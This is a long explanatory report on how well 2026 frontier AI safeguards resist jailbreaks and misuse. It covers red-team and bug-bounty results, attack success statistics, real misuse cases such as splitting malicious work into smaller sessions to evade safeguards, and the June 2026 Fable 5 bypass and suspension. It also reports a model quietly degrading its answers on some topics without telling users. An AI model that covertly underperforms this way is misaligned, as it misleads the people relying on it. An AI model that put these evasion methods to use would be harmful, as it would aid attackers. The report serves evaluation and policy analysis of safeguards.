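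Anthropic also ran a longer test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, and could restart or rewind the conversation whenever the system blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, though one of those, Opus 4.6, had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a jailbreak of the released system succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

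The bug bounty, which paid outsiders to find weaknesses, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Outside red-teaming organisations had not found one for long agentic tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

A clean record of this length limits how easy a universal jailbreak can have been to find. If the participants would find one on average every 1/*λ* hours, the chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is

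*P* = e^(−1,000*λ*)

The chance that participants find no weakness is 5 per cent if they would find one about every 333 hours on average, and about 14 per cent if they would find one about every 500 hours. The bounty is therefore good evidence against a weakness that its participants could find in a week, but weak evidence against one that takes a few months of full-time work. More skilled attackers might also succeed, as experts did against Anthropic's earlier classifier cascade.

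The Italian research institute AI4I tested Fable 5 independently soon after the launch. Its *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of automated attack. One AI model carried out the attacks, and three others decided by majority vote whether each apparent success was real. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. Requests disguised in a fixed way almost never succeeded, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the target's earlier answers. This pattern helps explain the perfect score against 30 public techniques, since a developer can prepare for a technique that is already public. Franco (2026), who heads the laboratory that ran the study, has since extended the test to Fable 5.1.

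### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the attack must reliably produce forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that its testers had found such an attack for every system they had examined.

The time needed to bypass safeguards had risen sharply for some systems. The Institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

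Progress outside biology was slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the Institute's figures as about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, attributes the gains to engineering effort, not to more intelligent models. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

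By 2026, the Institute was also testing stronger cyber safeguards. It developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but the Institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

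The Institute then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's account of these tests, adds that the attacks supported long tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, whereas jailbreaks usually make answers worse. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks reported to it, but the Institute expected further work to uncover similar ones. Callahan criticises OpenAI in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* for releasing the model anyway, because other companies' products would inherit its abilities.

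A criminal group could easily supply six or seven hours of expert work, but that figure does not show how long the group could keep using a live service before the developer noticed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one test in which the Institute's software sent thousands of questions before the model's safeguards failed. On a monitored service, that many attempts would give the developer many opportunities to close the account.

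Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as earlier ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. Neither result can be converted into hours of expert work, so neither shows whether the Institute's task has become harder.

### What Cisco's 88 per cent means

Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026). The headline gave a success rate of up to 88 per cent.

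That figure matches the highest result in a report Cisco had published in May, which covered harmful requests of every kind. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models with 2,006 single prompts each, and with a total of 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. An attack counted as successful if it met the attacker's objective under Cisco's labelling rules, whether or not the answer would help anyone cause serious harm. The objectives included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The table shows results for some of the models.

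| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The 88 per cent rate therefore applies to one model with one setting, and switching on the model's reasoning halved it. The figure is not an estimate of how often people can get help with biological weapons. Conley and Chang also tested models without the content filters that a finished product may have, and chose some prompts because they were difficult to resist.

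Single-prompt tests can be badly misleading about a model's safety. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but failed more than twice as often in longer exchanges. Nova 2 Lite showed the opposite pattern.

### Why the numbers differ so much

The tests differed in what the testers attacked, how hard they tried and what they counted as success.

| Test | Target | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
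|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, single cyber requests | Model with safeguards | One request, with or without a public technique | The model complies | None |
| Fable 5, bug bounty | Model with safeguards | Over 1,000 hours in total | A universal jailbreak | None |
| GPT-5.5, government test | Model with safeguards, cyber requests | Six hours by experts | A universal jailbreak | One |
| Cisco, 15 models | Models without product filters, all kinds of request | Several turns | The attacker's objective is met | 7.89–88.30% |

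Effort can change a result even if everything else stays the same. In figures that AI developers reported for models released up to July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers with ten tries could get past safeguards about half the time. These were prompt injections, inputs designed to make a model behave in ways that its safeguards should prevent. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate *p* of a single try would follow from

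1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives *p* ≈ 6.7 per cent. A developer could report a failure rate of 6.7 or 50 per cent for the same model and be correct both times. With 50 tries the figure would be about 97 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures, while repeating a method that the model always resists achieves nothing.

Test results depend just as much on what counts as success. A system can leak many individual answers and still have no known universal jailbreak. A model can also comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute warns that its compliance rates may not indicate risk.

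How well safeguards hold varies by subject because developers concentrate their strongest filters on a few areas, above all biology. In Cisco's test, 61.33 per cent of multi-turn attacks about murder succeeded, but only 3.70 per cent of those about bomb threats. Each figure comes from fewer than 80 attacks across all 15 models, so both are rough at best. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because developers can block them broadly without turning away many honest users.

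Testing the model alone is still useful if outside companies can use the model without the developer's filters. It is much less useful for judging a product like Fable, whose protection against dual-use requests comes mainly from its classifiers.

### What novices obtained

Most people who might misuse a model are not experts in attacking one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied what people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments could do at a computer with ordinary access to AI.

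In the study, ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each, and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those without AI could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the results. Those with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

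Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the number is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5 per cent, they are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, and converting back gives

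0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18 per cent

Accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large gain.

Novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without it and 22.2 per cent for experts using the internet. They also scored higher than the experts on a test about human pathogens, by 41.3 to 31.0 per cent, but lower on molecular biology. The UK AI Security Institute found that people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol in virology, compared with people who had only the internet.

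In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI made no significant difference to novices' scores on one long virology task (53.4 per cent with AI, 58.2 per cent without). Both groups had received the scientific paper that the task depended on. The researchers suggest that this removed the need to search for the right source, which AI could have helped with. The result is hard to interpret because participants' instructions lacked a required section and some models refused to help.

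The participants were often wrong without realising it. When those with AI said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Such errors would add up over a long project. The study included no laboratory work.

### Did safeguards get in the novices' way?

Of the participants with AI, 89.6 per cent gave no indication that they had difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

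This claim goes further than the evidence. The figure counts people who did not mention a problem in their written responses, and people may leave out an obstacle that delayed them only briefly. More importantly, the tasks were benchmark questions about dual-use biology, and a filter meant to block only help with known weapons should let many such questions through. The result shows that the safeguards left much useful biology open to novices, but not how the safeguards would have handled requests for help with a weapon.

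The models also date from mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter protections, became available halfway through, and only 11 per cent of participants used it. The study therefore provides little evidence about even the first models with strong biology classifiers. Since then, Anthropic has blocked most professional biology on Fable, and OpenAI has introduced a second model that checks conversations about biology.

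If researchers repeated the study on those products alone, participants would probably meet many more refusals, but the increase might be much smaller if participants could choose any model. In the 2026 BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the questions it should have refused to answer for a general user.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but false answer may deter a determined user better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Such a policy would be dangerous for everyone a filter blocks by mistake. For example, a doctor might act on the false answer instead of consulting another source, as they could after a refusal.

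### What developers find in real use

In September 2026, Anthropic published case studies of misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and weapons. The five biology cases show what the company's filters did when working scientists used Claude for research that could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic does not accuse these scientists of intending harm.

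The filters clearly affected two of the cases. They blocked the virus researchers' grant application and limited the bird-flu researcher to weaker models.

In the other three cases, the filters' rules allowed most or all of the work. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The project was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because its stated purpose was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and one of them told it to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports. Anthropic says its classifier blocked little of this work by design, because it targets known weapons that a novice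 might try to make, and these were new compounds with possible medical uses.

None of these three cases required a jailbreak. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its own access programme, but the cases support its view that a classifier cannot judge intent in advanced research and that the most capable biology models should go only to vetted users.

In some of the other cases, trained refusals and filters failed when users persisted. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building surveillance tools, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen got some help with software for guided weapons after safeguards had blocked many of its requests. The group later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

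A company engaged in illicit distillation (training its own model on the answers of another company's model without permission) sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. The low success rate per attempt offered little protection because the company could reuse those methods.

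Safeguards have also failed in real use, both by allowing dangerous answers and by blocking legitimate users. Constantin reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

### The cases nobody finds

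Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic described involved Fable or Mythos. This is weak evidence that their filters work. Fable 5 was public for less than three of the nine months, and anyone who wanted help with biology soon learned that it passed most such requests to Opus. Some misuse of Fable may also have gone unnoticed.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* welcomes the report as real evidence in a debate that often relies on hypotheticals. It says the most encouraging part is that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts. The report is good evidence that people try to misuse these models, but it doesn't show how many attempts Anthropic missed, because a company can describe only the cases it has detected. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) also points out that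 Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a fair sample even of those it detected.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its cases come from automated detection, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. If two of these methods worked independently, their overlap would give an estimate of the total:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases that each method finds, and *m* is the number that both find. In an invented example, automated detection finds 40 projects and outside tips lead to 20, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 20 / 10 = 80. Together the two methods have found 50, so about 30 remain undetected. The estimate would be too low if some groups were good at hiding from both methods, as a state programme might be. Even this rough calculation requires counts from each method, which case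 studies alone do not provide.

In one broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. A systematic search gives a better idea of how common such work is than a set of striking cases, but this one covered only activity that Anthropic could already connect to those institutions.

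## What happens when a leak is found?

In June 2026, researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of the model's release. The US government responded by restricting the model, and it was unavailable to all customers for more than two weeks. Much of the argument that followed was about how serious the leak had been. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge this.

### The June 2026 suspension

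Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government did not object.

By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a bypass that got Fable to identify software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. That day Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did within hours. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. According to Axios, at least five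 other companies also called officials.

Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government set a 90-minute deadline without any earlier sign that it considered Fable a threat. In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

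The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the government treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

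### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic called the flaws minor and previously known in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later tested this and found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

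In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

The government has explained its reasoning mostly through unnamed officials, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration, which wanted to be sure its national security systems were ready. Another person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem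 or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports the further argument that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Nolan (2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives.

Some of the distrust predated the leak. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and the administration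 was also fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the decision. The bypass probably triggered the order without being its only cause.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the right test of how much harm this leak could have done. It is less useful for addressing the officials' wider worry about what someone might get from the underlying model by going further. The Amazon report covered only the tasks its researchers tried, so the launch bug bounty is better evidence on that point. It had found no universal jailbreak but could not rule one out.

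Most outside specialists who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. The company had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had only asked for ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence.

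Dozens of security specialists, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that the government had left comparable OpenAI products alone. Their support is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The letter also contradicts Anthropic, which says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. If Anthropic is right, officials had some reason to hold Fable's filters to a higher standard than its rivals' filters.

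The order also raised legal doubts. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and might conflict with constitutional protection of speech.

According to press accounts, officials also demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can promise this. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published the proof that same month. It does not show that the remaining bypasses are easy to find or that they unlock anything dangerous. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow bypasses would in effect stop all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law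 with clear and fair procedures.

### The repair and its price

The administration wanted the problem fixed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* quotes David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, as hoping that Anthropic would fix it and that Fable would return to general release as soon as possible.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

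The Commerce Department, which had ordered the restrictions, has its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre examined the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed and the repaired version. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8. It did not say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, could use other models.

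Her criticism looks stronger because Anthropic decided in September to let all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities, which is broadly what the bypass had made possible. The company had spent part of the summer blocking work it then decided to allow. Anthropic might reply that it needed the time to learn which searches were safe to permit, and it had said from the start that it would refine the classifier.

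### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic now sorts jailbreaks by how much dangerous behaviour they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request lies in the safety margin and is probably harmless, though it may sometimes involve more ambiguous work. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

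Under this scheme, a wide margin catches more attacks and also makes some leaks less serious, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches mostly harmless material. A developer with a strict filter will therefore receive reports of "jailbreaks" that obtain material a more permissive competitor gives to everyone.

On 30 June Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far in the minor category. That fits the flaw-finding in the Amazon report, but the exploit demonstration is harder to place. In Anthropic's list from early July, finding flaws that other models can find counts as low-risk dual use, which overlaps with the margin. Developing exploits counts as high-risk dual use, alongside penetration testing and breaking out of a virtual machine, and Anthropic intends Fable's classifiers to block it. Calling the whole leak minor therefore depends on the finding that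 weaker models could write the same code.

### Scoring the June bypass

The three categories describe what a jailbreak unlocks, but a company deciding how quickly to respond also needs to know how soon someone could use it. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

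Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. Capability gain and breadth measure what the attacker obtains. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability measure how quickly the jailbreak could become a real problem. The table applies these criteria to the June bypass.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Published facts about the June bypass | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
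| Capability gain | Output that greatly speeds up even experts, compared with existing tools | Weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code | Zero, on Anthropic's evidence |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It worked on several flaws, but the range of tasks is not public | Above zero, otherwise unknown |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who has the technique needs little effort or skill to turn it into an attack | Moussouris found the bypass easy, but some results took several manual steps | Cannot be scored |
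| Discoverability | The technique is public, or very easy to find | Press reports made it public within days | Maximum after publication, unknown before |

If a bypass scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends there. The June bypass would therefore be rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it was. A company using the scale would have had no reason to treat it as an emergency, let alone withdraw the model.

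This result depends almost entirely on one measurement by Anthropic itself. The company reports that other models could find the flaws, but not how often they succeeded or how many false alarms they raised. Those details matter because the draft gives a lower score when an expert has to pick the useful results out of many wrong ones. If Fable found the flaws much more reliably than the other models, its capability gain might be above zero, and then the three other criteria would count.

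Graders may raise the final level above the calculated one but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other open findings. None of these conditions clearly applies to the June case. The flaws were known or, according to Moussouris, planted by the researchers for the test, and Anthropic had a working fix within weeks.

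A CJS-0 rating would probably not reassure officials who feared what else might get through. The scale grades a demonstrated jailbreak, and a quick, easy bypass could still be a sign that the filter as a whole is weak. Someone would have to investigate that separately, by trying to extend the technique to more dangerous tasks.

### What has become of the scale

Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft and does not appear to have published a later version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, two researchers who test AI safeguards, welcomed it in August. Their paper, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), urged other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons.

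Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, was more cautious because of the history of a similar scale for ordinary software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US agencies used it to set repair deadlines. But a severity score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US government has since replaced the rules based on CVSS with ones that consider such factors.

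The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because none of its four criteria covers what the model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's working systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the AI companies do have a conflict of interest, since a developer that grades its own leaks has an obvious reason to give them low scores.

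In the meantime, Anthropic has made the government several promises that do not depend on the scale. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before release. It will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for independent testing. If this arrangement had been working well in June, officials could have compared the Amazon report with their own tests before deciding what to do.

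### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where many companies receive reports of security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found its terms unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It promised to have a team monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed them.

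Biology has nearly the opposite arrangement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic grades their work against an internal rubric. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's bounty programme for biological and similar weapons imposes comparable secrecy, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

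Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak in biology could do great harm before the developer blocks it. But the same technique may work on several companies' models, and the agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers tell governments and other affected developers at once and describe their work in general terms after a repair. This would preserve most of the protection that secrecy provides.

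Other companies offer less. As of August, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but had no way to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

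A researcher who reports a jailbreak and gets no answer may publish it to force the company to fix it, and a less scrupulous one may sell it. Companies may have a legal reason to keep quiet, because a record of known risks could help someone who later sues them for negligence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after developers had a limited time to make repairs, and the developers would jointly pay for rewards. The proposal is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

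In June 2026, by contrast, Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass, and the government learned of it from a chief executive's phone call. A clearinghouse could have given officials an independent assessment of the leak, although it would not have resolved their dispute with Anthropic over who had access to Mythos. University researchers took a first step in July by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT centre's existing process, though developers can still choose whether to respond.

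## How far should the list of withheld subjects reach, and must users be told?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began withholding help on subjects other than weapons and hacking. Anthropic limited what Fable 5 would do for people building advanced AI models or copying its abilities, and in December both companies announced safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. The harm in these areas is less direct than that from a weapon, and the developer may have a commercial reason to refuse. Anthropic hid one of the limits from the users it affected until they objected.

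### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the controversy to a statement on page 13 that Anthropic had limited the model's help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were building pre-training systems, spreading training across many computers, and designing AI chips.

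Fable's biology and cyber filters passed requests to Opus and told the user. Under the new limits, Fable still answered, but Anthropic made the answer worse and did not notify the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original wording, which names three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding instructions that the user cannot see.
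- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations while it answers, to push its processing in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains the model lightly by adjusting a small set of weights and leaving the rest alone.

Weakening one skill without disturbing others is hard. Anthropic reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. According to the passage thezvi quotes, the company expected the launch version to have little effect on anything except frontier AI development.

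Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Those few organisations might have encountered them often. If 0.1 per cent of organisations sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the share of their requests affected would be

0.03 / 0.1 = 30 per cent

If they sent ten times as much traffic as the average organisation, the share would be 3 per cent.

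Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable could speed up AI development elsewhere, and it feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips and reduce the lead of the United States and its allies.

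### The objections and the reversal

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to pass the affected requests to a weaker model, as it did for other subjects. The inconsistency made him suspect that the company was mainly protecting its market position.

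In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Ball thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. If so, the policy could also make people more suspicious of safeguards that give the developer no commercial advantage, such as those against biological weapons.

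Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model to build the next one while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed the opposite rule, under which the leading laboratory would not use its top model for frontier research but everyone else could. He said the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but that holds only until another developer uses the top model to build a better one. Howard's rule would probably spread power more evenly, but it might not slow AI development at all.

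Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said the limits would not affect the vast majority of AI research. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the limits had caused it.

Late on 10 June, about a day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests do. Anthropic now labels such refusals "frontier_llm" for software that calls the model directly. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction.

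That satisfied some critics but not others. thezvi considers the secrecy a serious mistake but thinks Anthropic may legitimately stop rivals from using its model to build their own, even if its motives are partly competitive. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Copying a model through its answers

Anthropic treats distillation, or training one model on another's answers, as a safety matter because someone could use it to build a model with abilities close to Fable's and release it without appropriate safeguards. At launch, Fable visibly passed requests flagged as distillation attempts to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

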